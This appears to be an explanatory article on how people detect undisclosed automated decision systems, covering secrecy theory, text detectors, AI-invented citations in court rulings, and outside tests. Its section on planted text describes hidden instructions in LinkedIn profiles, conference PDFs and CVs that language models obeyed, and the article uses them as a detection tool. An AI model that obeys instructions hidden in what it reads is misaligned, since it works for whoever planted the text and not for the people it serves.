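# How people discover that an undisclosed automated system is making decisions about them

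## What it means for an automated system to be undisclosed

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces a score, flag or recommendation that influences one. Welfare agencies use such systems to check claims for fraud, tax authorities to choose whom to audit, employers to sort job applications and lenders to refuse credit. A system is undisclosed when the organisation using it has not let the people affected know that it exists or that it is used in a given kind of decision. Outsiders then have to discover it. An outsider is anyone without authorised access, including the people affected, lawyers, journalists, researchers, campaigners and ordinary legislators.

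### From fixed rules to agents

Much of this software is simple. Australia's freedom of information regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), covers systems "from simple calculators to machine learning" in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). Most Australian federal systems are closer to calculators, such as a program that works out a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Risk scores are more complicated. A statistical model, usually built from past cases, estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or a loan to go unpaid, and staff or other software act on that estimate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) also includes language models that write an assessment or recommendation, and AI agents that carry out a series of decisions on an operator's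 behalf.

Even simple systems can do serious damage. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments based on "income averaging", which spread a year's earnings evenly across the year. A Royal Commission found that the scheme did not comply with the income rules in Australian social security law.

Legal definitions are often narrower than the one above. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the British rules in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026. The special safeguards for automated decisions apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. Software that only applies a rule that a human set, such as a checkout that rejects certain payment cards,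 does not make a decision in this sense. Even someone seriously harmed by such software may therefore get no help from these safeguards.

The condition about human involvement separates full automation from a recommendation that a person signs. The ICO requires more than a signature. The reviewer has to consider the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant facts into account and have the authority to change the result. This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks do not count. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. A human resources manager who looks at clocking-in data and then decides to warn a late employee does count as human involvement.

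An organisation can say in good faith that a person makes its decisions and be wrong. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the ICO had gathered evidence from more than 30 employers, most of which believed that their tools only supported decisions. The organisation holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the software.

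### Three things an outsider may not know

People outside an organisation may not know that it has an automated system, that it used the system in their case, or how the system works. Discovering each of these takes different evidence, as an invented example shows.

Daniel claims help with his rent. Six weeks later he gets a letter, with a caseworker's name at the bottom, refusing the claim for lack of evidence of his circumstances. Daniel does not know that a fraud model scored every new claim that month. His claim scored 81 out of 100, high enough to be sent to a review team. The team asked him for more documents than usual, and a caseworker refused the claim when one was missing.

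Daniel needs evidence about the department to learn that the model exists. This could come from a contract notice, a line in an annual report or a former employee, and it doesn't have to mention him.

That evidence would not show that the department used the model on his claim. The department might have been using it only in certain offices, or have switched it on a week after he applied. To show that the model was used on his claim, he needs a record about himself: the score, the referral in his file, or a dated log entry.

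Even if he knew his score was 81, he would not know that it was high because he had moved house twice in a year. To find that out, he would need the list of inputs and the weight of each, or a large number of decided claims to compare. He would also need the error rates to argue that the model wrongly flags people who move often, because a single file cannot show a pattern.

British benefit claimants face a similar problem. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes a unit of the Department for Work and Pensions that flags claims with a high fraud risk for a review team. The public does not know the full extent of the department's use of such automated tools. A companion piece, *Automated state decision making*, discusses how a lawyer can tell whether AI flagged a particular client's claim. It notes that it is hard to learn enough about how the official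 and the software interacted to judge whether the official was meaningfully involved.

It can be hard even to find out whether an agency automates decisions. In October 2025, OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 agencies whose governing laws permit automated decisions, and looked for outside evidence where an agency had disclosed nothing. Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions, but none of the four was clear about how. Outside sources pointed to likely use at another 9%. For the remaining 74%, the staff could not establish whether the agency used automation at all. They did not ask the agencies, and an agency that is allowed to automate decisions may not do so. Some of that 74% may therefore have had nothing to disclose, but a member of the public has no way of telling which.

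### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes between shallow secrets, which people know exist without knowing what they contain, and deep secrets, which people don't know exist. He builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what the boss said there, faces a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep. Pozen defines a government secret as deep when a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can learn about it, check it or influence it. A government secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what.

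Most secrets fall somewhere between these poles, and Pozen proposes four measures of depth:

- How many people know that there is a secret. Each additional person is another possible leak, and another source of fragments that outsiders can piece together.
- What sorts of people know. If only a department's fraud analysts know about a scoring model, the secret is deeper than if its lawyers and an outside auditor know too, because people with other duties are more likely to object.
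- How much they know. A published rule that officials may withhold the details of fraud checks gives people some notice, even though it reveals no particular check.
- How soon they know. Disclosure counts for most while outsiders can still influence the policy. If Daniel's department announced its model after scoring a million claims, the secret would have been deep for as long as it mattered.

A secret's depth also depends on how one describes it. Most people assume that a welfare department looks for fraud, so Daniel's model is hardly a secret when described that generally, but almost nobody would guess that the department counts changes of address. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and offers no general solution. A vague public statement that an agency "uses data to prevent fraud" might make the secret a little shallower without helping anyone who wants to contest a decision.

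The theory fits automated systems imperfectly in one respect. Pozen adopts Scheppele's definition of a secret as something its keeper conceals on purpose, but many automated systems are unknown only because nobody thought to mention them. The effect on Daniel is the same in either case, though an agency that was merely silent may simply answer when somebody asks.

A legal right to information gives the least help to people who know little about a system, because someone has to ask first. A freedom of information (FOI) request is a legal demand for records that a public body holds, subject to exemptions. In the United States, the requester must reasonably describe the records, which nobody can do for a system they have never heard of. A lawsuit also requires some initial information. Pozen calls this the "problem of prerequisite knowledge" and argues that it affects every mechanism that depends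 on an outsider making a specific demand. Such mechanisms may even push officials towards deeper secrecy to avoid these demands. They can still expose deep secrets by luck, since documents released for one purpose sometimes reveal something that nobody was looking for.

Pozen puts more hope in requiring officials to disclose general information without being asked. They would have to report that they had taken a certain type of action, their reasons, and their legal authority, but could withhold sensitive details. For an automated system, this could mean publishing its name and purpose but not the model's weights. That turns a deep secret into a shallow one, which outsiders can then ask about.

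### Why organisations do not disclose

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) listed three likely reasons for the British government's secrecy about its algorithms: fear that people would use the information to get round the rules, fear of harming suppliers' commercial interests, and poor record-keeping. Security and the lack of any duty to disclose are also reasons, and there is a reasonable case for each.

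The worry about gaming is most persuasive for fraud detection, tax audits and security screening, where some of the people being checked are actively trying to get past. Cofone and Strandburg set four conditions for gaming to be a serious risk. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern something that people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it. If Daniel's model gave extra points to claims filed after midnight, fraudsters who learned of this would file at noon, and the department would be right to keep that detail secret. Disclosing that the model used his past addresses would carry less risk, because nobody can easily undo a move. Applicants also can't manipulate the system's objectives or the data used to build it. The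 risk of gaming therefore justifies withholding some details of how a system works, but rarely the fact that it exists.

The case for trade secrecy is strongest when a company has spent its own money on a product that it sells to many customers, because firms would have less reason to invest if competitors could copy their designs and undercut them. The case weakens as public money replaces the company's own. Cofone and Strandburg see no justification for secrecy when a government builds its own system, and often little when it commissions a custom one, since the contract price already covers development. Secrecy remains plausible for a product bought more or less off the shelf. In practice, suppliers' contracts often include confidentiality terms, which agencies then cite to justify secrecy.

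In security, even a small disclosure can matter, because an adversary can combine harmless-looking fragments into a picture of the whole. Pozen accepts this argument but points out that it has no natural limit, since almost any fact could be a useful fragment. Deep secrecy is also easiest to justify in security, because some operations fail as soon as their targets suspect that they exist. A few screening systems, including classified ones, may fail in the same way.

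Poor record-keeping often explains why an agency has not disclosed a system, though it does less to justify it. Maxwell and Tomlinson note that an agency may not keep the relevant records centrally, or at all, and that the officials who knew about a system may have moved on. Even an honest agency can then fail to answer a question about the system. Informal AI use makes this worse. An official who pastes a claimant's letter into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a view has used AI in a decision, but the agency has bought no dedicated system and made no record that anyone could later find.

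Often no law requires disclosure. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 and found that only 18% require disclosure of government AI systems. These are about 24 countries, including Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands. This was the weakest result for any indicator in the index, while 58% of countries have some framework on the transparency of AI in general. The 18% covers requirements on paper, and actual disclosure may well be rarer, since the researchers found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active frameworks across all the topics in the index.

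New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how government agencies should automate decisions, as the New Zealand Law Commission noted in April 2026 when it announced a review. In Australia, organisations subject to the federal privacy principles must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The best argument against a duty to disclose automated decisions is that a rule broad enough to cover every risk model could also cover every spreadsheet, and the resulting paperwork would be expensive and make the important entries hard to find.

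Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these reasons are sincere. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers can invoke gaming or trade secrets to hide bias, errors or poor design. They suggest first disclosing facts that would not help people game the system or reveal trade secrets, such as its error rates and how its outcomes differ between groups, and requiring further disclosure if those look bad.

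### From a first clue to proof

Exposure usually starts with a clue, such as a strange decision, several clients with the same story, or an unfamiliar product name in a contract. Next, the organisation or a reliable record confirms that the system exists. Investigators can then request documents by name, which may show how the system works and whom it affects. Proof that the system influenced a decision about a particular person tends to come last, if at all, because it depends on records about that person. A leak can skip the early steps, and people who request their own files may find a score there before the public knows the system exists.

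Discovering undisclosed systems is a slow and patchy process. Maxwell and Tomlinson found in 2020 that British researchers and advocacy groups relied mainly on freedom of information requests and anecdotes. These methods had made possible a legal challenge to an algorithm that the Home Office used to filter visa applications, but they took a lot of resources and could uncover a problem only after a system had affected thousands of people.

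Outsiders have nine main ways to move along this path:

- Signs in the decision itself, such as odd wording or implausible speed, can suggest that software had a part in it.
- Outside tests compare how a suspected system treats cases that differ in one respect.
- Contracts, budgets, job advertisements and website code sometimes name a system that nobody announced.
- Notices and access requests, where the law provides for them, can tell people what data an organisation holds about them and, in some countries, the logic of an automated decision.
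- FOI requests can produce a public body's internal documents, provided that the requester knows roughly what to ask for.
- Lawsuits can force an opponent to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a stage called discovery, or disclosure in some countries.
- Legislative committees, auditors and public inquiries may have powers to demand evidence that an ordinary citizen could not get.
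- Journalists can connect scattered cases, and insiders can reveal a system that no outsider knew to ask about.
- Algorithm registers list systems in use. Governments and regulators keep some of them and campaigners keep others, such as the Public Law Project's British register, which had recorded 55 tools as of 2025.

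## Signs in a decision that a machine made it

The person who receives a decision, or the lawyer or adviser who reads it for them, is usually the first to suspect that a machine made it. The signs are odd wording or layout, invented facts or citations, errors that nobody familiar with the case would make, replies that come too fast or at strange hours, and reasons that match those in other people's letters. All of these can also have ordinary causes.

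### Wording and layout

A letter may seem machine-written because it is fluent but includes little about the case, or because the formatting looks wrong. A stray line such as "Here is a revised version of your letter" almost proves that someone used a chatbot. A blank where a name should be suggests only a mail merge, which offices have used for decades. In Britain, a tax specialist's suspicion that AI was writing the tax authority's letters about research tax relief led to a freedom of information request.

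Punctuation can be a subtler sign. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had leading language models guess which company's AI wrote a story, news article or opinion piece and explain why. Their reasons often involved punctuation: OpenAI's GPT models drop the comma before the last item in a list, and Anthropic's Claude puts spaces around dashes. Such habits prove little in an official letter, because many British offices drop that comma as house style.

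The style of a letter is also evidence only about who wrote it, and someone or something else may have made the decision. An official can decide a case alone and ask a chatbot to tidy the wording. A scoring model can also pick out a claim for refusal, and the office can send paragraphs that a civil servant wrote in 2009. The wording of Daniel's letter, in the earlier example, could not have revealed his fraud score. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, from October 2026, describes two generative AI tools that the British Home Office uses in every asylum decision. One summarises the claimant's case, and the Home Office does not tell claimants about it. An official who reads the summary before writing the letter may leave no trace of AI in the text.

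### What text detectors can establish

Anyone with a suspicious letter can run it through a detector, which estimates whether AI wrote it. The best detectors are now very accurate on suitable material. Desai and colleagues tested several on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's general-purpose model, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

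Those results may not carry over to official letters. The test documents averaged 751 words and included student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and academic writing. A refusal letter is often shorter and mostly made of stock paragraphs. Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 recent news articles. The models flagged 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human as machine-written. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody could confirm who wrote the articles.

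Text written by both a person and AI is harder to detect, and it is probably common in offices where staff edit AI drafts or have AI polish their own. In a smaller sample, the best model correctly labelled 81% of texts in which AI had written or reworked a person's ideas, while one specialised detector was right on only 48%. Some of those texts had received very light edits, so a miss was not always a serious mistake. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that rules allowing reviewers to use AI only for polishing cannot currently be enforced.

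Treating "mixed" verdicts as AI catches more AI-written text but also wrongly accuses more people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays plain "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

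The choice of detector also matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first, while Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. Even good detectors give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which an older version of Pangram had labelled human and half AI. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of them, including 108 that Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human.

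Suppliers advertise even better figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram and a 0.08% false-positive rate for GPTZero. Small independent tests can't confirm error rates that low. Neither detector made a mistake on the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about one time in seven.

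The false-positive rate matters so much because most letters may well be human. Suppose that an office sends 1,000 letters, of which AI wrote 50. A detector catches 90% of the AI letters and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then flags 45 letters correctly and 19 wrongly, so about 30% of its accusations are false. These numbers are only illustrative. In general, if AI wrote a share *p* of the letters, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the false share of its accusations is

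*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

The table uses the same 1,000 letters and adds the rates that Desai and colleagues measured. It assumes the 97% catch rate holds throughout, which is a high estimate for letters.

| AI letters caught | Human letters wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (illustrative) | 2% (illustrative) | 45 | 19 | 30% |
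| 97% | 0.01% | 48.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 48.5 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 97% | 5% | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49% |

An outsider also doesn't know how many of the office's letters AI writes. If AI wrote only 5 of the 1,000, about 82% of the illustrative detector's flags would be wrong, compared with about 2% if it wrote 500. Testing more letters from the same office helps less than one might expect, because if the detector misclassifies a stock paragraph once, it will do so every time. A flag is a good reason to ask the office whether it uses AI, but weak evidence for an accusation.

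### Invented facts and citations

Language models sometimes produce made-up quotations, cases and events. A reader can check these against the record, so they are easier to act on than the writing style. In July 2025, lawyers caught such errors in the rulings of two US federal judges.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled in a securities case about the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). The ruling misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed numerous quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day, explaining in his order only that the court had entered it in error.

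On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. According to the Magnolia Tribune, lawyers on both sides noticed that his order named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and cited allegations that were not in the complaint. The state's lawyers asked for a correction two days later. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that Wingate replaced the order but refused to explain the errors beyond calling them "clerical".

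The lawyers had shown that the rulings were wrong, but not why. The explanation came after Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another generative AI tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the court's docket by mistake, without the usual checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* made the letters public. Even with lawyers on both sides and a senator asking questions, the public waited at least three months after each ruling for a confirmed cause. A benefit claimant without a lawyer might never look up the cited cases.

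People make similar mistakes, and a Canadian case from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell them from a machine's. The Refugee Protection Division, part of the Immigration and Refugee Board, had taken away a man's refugee status in 2024, quoting the Federal Court as saying that harassment was consistently held to be a serious crime. In *Horvath v. Canada*, Judge Angus Grant found that no such statement existed and sent the case back. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, had good reason to blame AI but did not think the tribunal had used it. He suspected the adjudicator had carelessly misread a large bundle of case law.

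The board told Mach that it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. This is weak evidence for Ivanyi's view, because Neals's chambers also banned generative AI for legal research and the intern used it anyway.

### Errors that nobody familiar with the case would make

Some decisions contain mistakes that someone who had read the file would be unlikely to make. In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter described her duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, and said they did not match the work experience she had claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé had never done such work or claimed to. IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

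Unusually, the letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. It also stated that an officer had verified the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. An earlier briefing note from the department, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, ruled out using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications, but listed summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. A summary can easily influence a decision, so these two uses are hard to separate.

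Adé's lawyer believed that the software had invented the job description. That is plausible, but Moving2Canada (2026) notes that the department had used a completely different occupation code from the one in the application. A clerk who typed the wrong code or mixed up two files could have caused the same refusal. The application file might show which explanation is right. A mix-up is more likely if the robot panels appear in another applicant's papers, while the lawyer is probably right if they appear only in a generated summary.

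Simple rules can also produce absurd results. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, could attribute earnings to fortnights in which a person had not worked. Such an error recurs in every case with the same facts, whereas a clerk's mistake usually affects one file.

### Fast replies and odd hours

A refusal that arrives in the middle of the night, or minutes after someone submits a long application, suggests that no person read the application. Derek Mobley, who later sued the hiring-software company Workday, received one job rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying.

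The time on a message shows when the system sent it, but someone may have made the decision the previous afternoon. Offices often send mail in overnight batches, and some employ staff in other time zones. A very quick refusal may also come from a simple filter, such as one that rejects applicants without a required licence. A long wait doesn't rule out automation either. Daniel waited six weeks for a decision that a score had influenced.

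Speed is better evidence when someone can count decisions, though an ordinary applicant doesn't have those counts. For example, an official whose name appeared on 400 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day would have had about 68 seconds for each. The official might have approved every one, but could hardly have given each the kind of review that Britain's data protection regulator regards as meaningful.

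### The same reasons in many letters

Identical paragraphs in different people's letters show that an office reuses text. Offices did this long before AI because consistent wording is quicker to write and easier to check. Canadian visa refusals are the best-documented example. Officers there use Chinook, a tool that displays application data and helps them prepare reasons. Applicants have argued in court that Chinook amounted to AI or made their refusals unfair. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) explains that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) describes it as a tool built on Microsoft Excel that contains no AI for decision-making and does not recommend outcomes.

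Canadian courts want evidence of what the tool did in the particular case. In *Raja*, the applicant pointed out that Chinook could generate notes faster than a traditional review, but lost because nothing proved that it had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that boilerplate can be proper but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. An applicant can therefore win without proving anything about the software, whose role may stay unknown. In *Mehrara*, the court cautioned that routinely deleting what such tools generate may not be best practice. Once an office has deleted that material, nobody can check whether the tool contributed to an error.

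Decisions that repeat the same mistake as well as the same paragraph are a stronger sign of automation than decisions that share only the wording. Lawyers in Michigan noticed a shared mistake after October 2013, when the state introduced MiDAS, an automated system for unemployment claims. Jennifer Lord, an employment lawyer, told Robotics Law Journal (2019) about a "rush of people calling us" whom the state had accused of fraud. Colleagues at other firms were getting the same calls. Lord's team then learned that the state agency had bought MiDAS and laid off its fraud detection unit.

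The calls alone could have had another cause, such as a staff crackdown or a confusing new form. The clients' papers suggested that many of the accusations were false, and the purchase and the layoffs suggested that the software was the cause. Lord's firm sued in September 2015, and Michigan Public (2015) reported that some clients had clear documentation, including letters from former employers. According to Government Technology, MiDAS had decided cases without human backup for almost two years, until 7 August 2015.

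The first official figures came more than a year later. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of those the state had re-examined were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number of wrong findings as 20,965 of 22,427 re-examined cases.

The final review, in August 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had resolved on its own and 44% of the 22,589 the computer had passed to an investigator. In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

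"Wrong" in these figures means wrong about fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In an interim breakdown in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 5% of reversals involved no overpayment at all. The 44% means that false accusations were common even where a person had handled the case, so a claimant could not have worked out from a false accusation alone that the computer had acted by itself.

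Lord could see the pattern because many accused people called the same firm. Steve Gray, a claimant advocate, exposed flaws in MiDAS and later became the agency's director, Bridge Michigan reported. But lawyers and advocates hear mainly from people who think they have been wronged, so they could not tell from their caseloads how often the system was right. The state had to reopen its own files to establish the error rate, and the full figures arrived nearly four years after MiDAS began.

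## Testing a suspected system from outside

The Michigan lawyers could study only the people who happened to call them, but outside testers can gather evidence deliberately, without the organisation's cooperation. They can make requests that ought to get the same answer, hide text that only a language model would act on, or measure how a large collection of writing has changed since chatbots appeared.

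### Matched comparisons

In a matched comparison, people make requests that differ in only one respect. Two job applications might be identical except for the applicant's age. If employers reject the older applicant far more often across many pairs, age is the likely reason. In a simpler version, many people make the same request at the same time and compare the answers.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) used the simpler version on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. The think tank ran the study with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Most joined an hour-long video call where researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. Volunteers entered the store's address instead of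 their own, so that delivery distance could not explain any difference in price. They then sent screenshots of the prices and bought nothing.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets varied by about 7%, which the researchers calculated as $1,200 a year for a household of four. That is the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest, so most families would lose less.

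Because everyone shopped at the same time, ordinary price changes could not explain the results. One group shopped together in a conference room and got similar results, which makes location an unlikely cause. The researchers also found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned prices to shoppers at random, although a study of this size could have missed a small link.

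The screenshots proved that Instacart treated shoppers differently, but not that software was responsible. The evidence for that came from Instacart. It had bought Eversight, a company that makes AI pricing software, in 2022, and it told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." When the researchers asked for comment, Instacart confirmed that ten retailers were running price tests on its platform. Without such material, an outsider would find it harder to rule out human causes, since two officials can easily reach different decisions on identical visa applications without software.

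The study led Instacart to end all tests of item prices on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after publication. In its announcement, Instacart repeated that the tests had never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts on shoppers. In January 2026, New York's Attorney General asked Instacart for more information about its algorithmic pricing.

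### Volunteers, accounts and the law

Such tests need extra volunteers because many may not provide usable data. Groundwork Collaborative could use data from only 193 of its 437 volunteers. Some did not want to open an Instacart account, and others chose the wrong store, picked the wrong size of cereal box or sent incomplete screenshots.

The number of volunteers needed depends on how rare the different treatment is. If a share *s* of people get it, the chance that at least one of *n* volunteers does is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. At the Seattle Safeway, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest basket price, so a test there would need 36 volunteers for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

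Detecting a difference in yes-or-no decisions usually takes many test cases. If employers interview 20% of younger applicants and 15% of older ones, a tester would need about 900 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. The need for so many tests is one reason people who already use a system, such as ride-hailing drivers, sometimes pool their own records instead.

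Invented applicants also raise legal problems because many websites' terms of service forbid false accounts and automated data collection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious accounts would not commit a crime under the main federal computer-crime law merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The Instacart volunteers largely avoided this problem because they were real people using their own accounts.

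Government decisions are harder to test. Daniel, the claimant in the earlier example, could not submit a second claim with a different address history to see whether his score fell. Making a false claim for benefits is usually an offence, whatever the motive.

### Planted text

A tester can hide an instruction in a document, for instance in white letters on a white page. A human reader will not notice it, but a language model that receives the full text may follow it.

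Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI was writing the recruitment messages he received on LinkedIn. He added a line to his profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan. The Daily Dot's *Can’t believe this actually works* (2025) reports that a recruiter's email soon arrived with the recipe. Another user later got recruiters' bots to write in mock Old English and call him "My Lord", according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*. Results like these are good evidence that AI wrote a message, but not that AI chose whom to contact.

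The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used planted text on a much larger scale in 2026. Some of the researchers reviewing submissions had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. They then searched the reviews for the phrases.

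Choosing the two phrases at random protects innocent reviewers. The phrases are unrelated to anyone's writing style, so a reviewer is very unlikely to use both by chance. If the organisers had searched for words typical of AI, they would have accused anyone who naturally writes that way every time.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review because they had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only commenting on it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban.

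Planted text missed far more language model use than it caught. It flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In their anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, even though the survey excluded those already caught. The detector Pangram classed only about half of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Planted text mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer straight into their review. It usually misses those who type in a few questions or rewrite the result. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

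Models may also ignore the instruction. Rao and colleagues found that one type of planted phrase, a made-up citation, appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. When the ICML organisers tested newer models shortly before the submission deadline, most complied more than 80% of the time. Developers are training models to resist hidden instructions, because criminals use them too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in one security firm's test, the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Planted text will probably become less reliable, although that test simulated attacks and a model might still agree to a harmless request for an odd phrase.

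People sometimes find the hidden text as well. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions to catch AI peer reviews. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes how computer scientist Sören Auer saw them after converting a PDF to a Word document. He assumed the paper's authors were trying to cheat and at first rejected the paper. He also objected to treating reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers. One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write, so it would be weak evidence of AI use on its own.

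Job applicants are less likely than conference organisers to detect software by planting an instruction. An employer's software may only produce a score that the applicant never sees, so the phrase the instruction asks for would have nowhere to appear. Many systems also split a CV into fields such as skills and job titles before scoring it, as *ResumeShield* (2026) points out, so the instruction may have no effect. An ordinary reply is therefore only weak evidence that the employer didn't use software.

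Hiding text in a CV to test for automated screening can also backfire. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real CVs. More than 90% of it listed extra skills or experience to improve the applicant's chances and contained no instructions. The hiring platform that supplied the CVs now screens for hidden text, and it may not distinguish an applicant who is testing the system from one who is trying to deceive it.

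### Estimates for a whole body of text

Someone with thousands of documents can estimate how much of the writing came from AI without deciding who wrote any particular one. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for reviews at AI conferences. They treated the reviews as a mixture:

*D* = (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

Here *D* is the pattern of words in the reviews under study, *P* is the pattern in human writing, *Q* is the pattern in AI writing, and α is the AI share.

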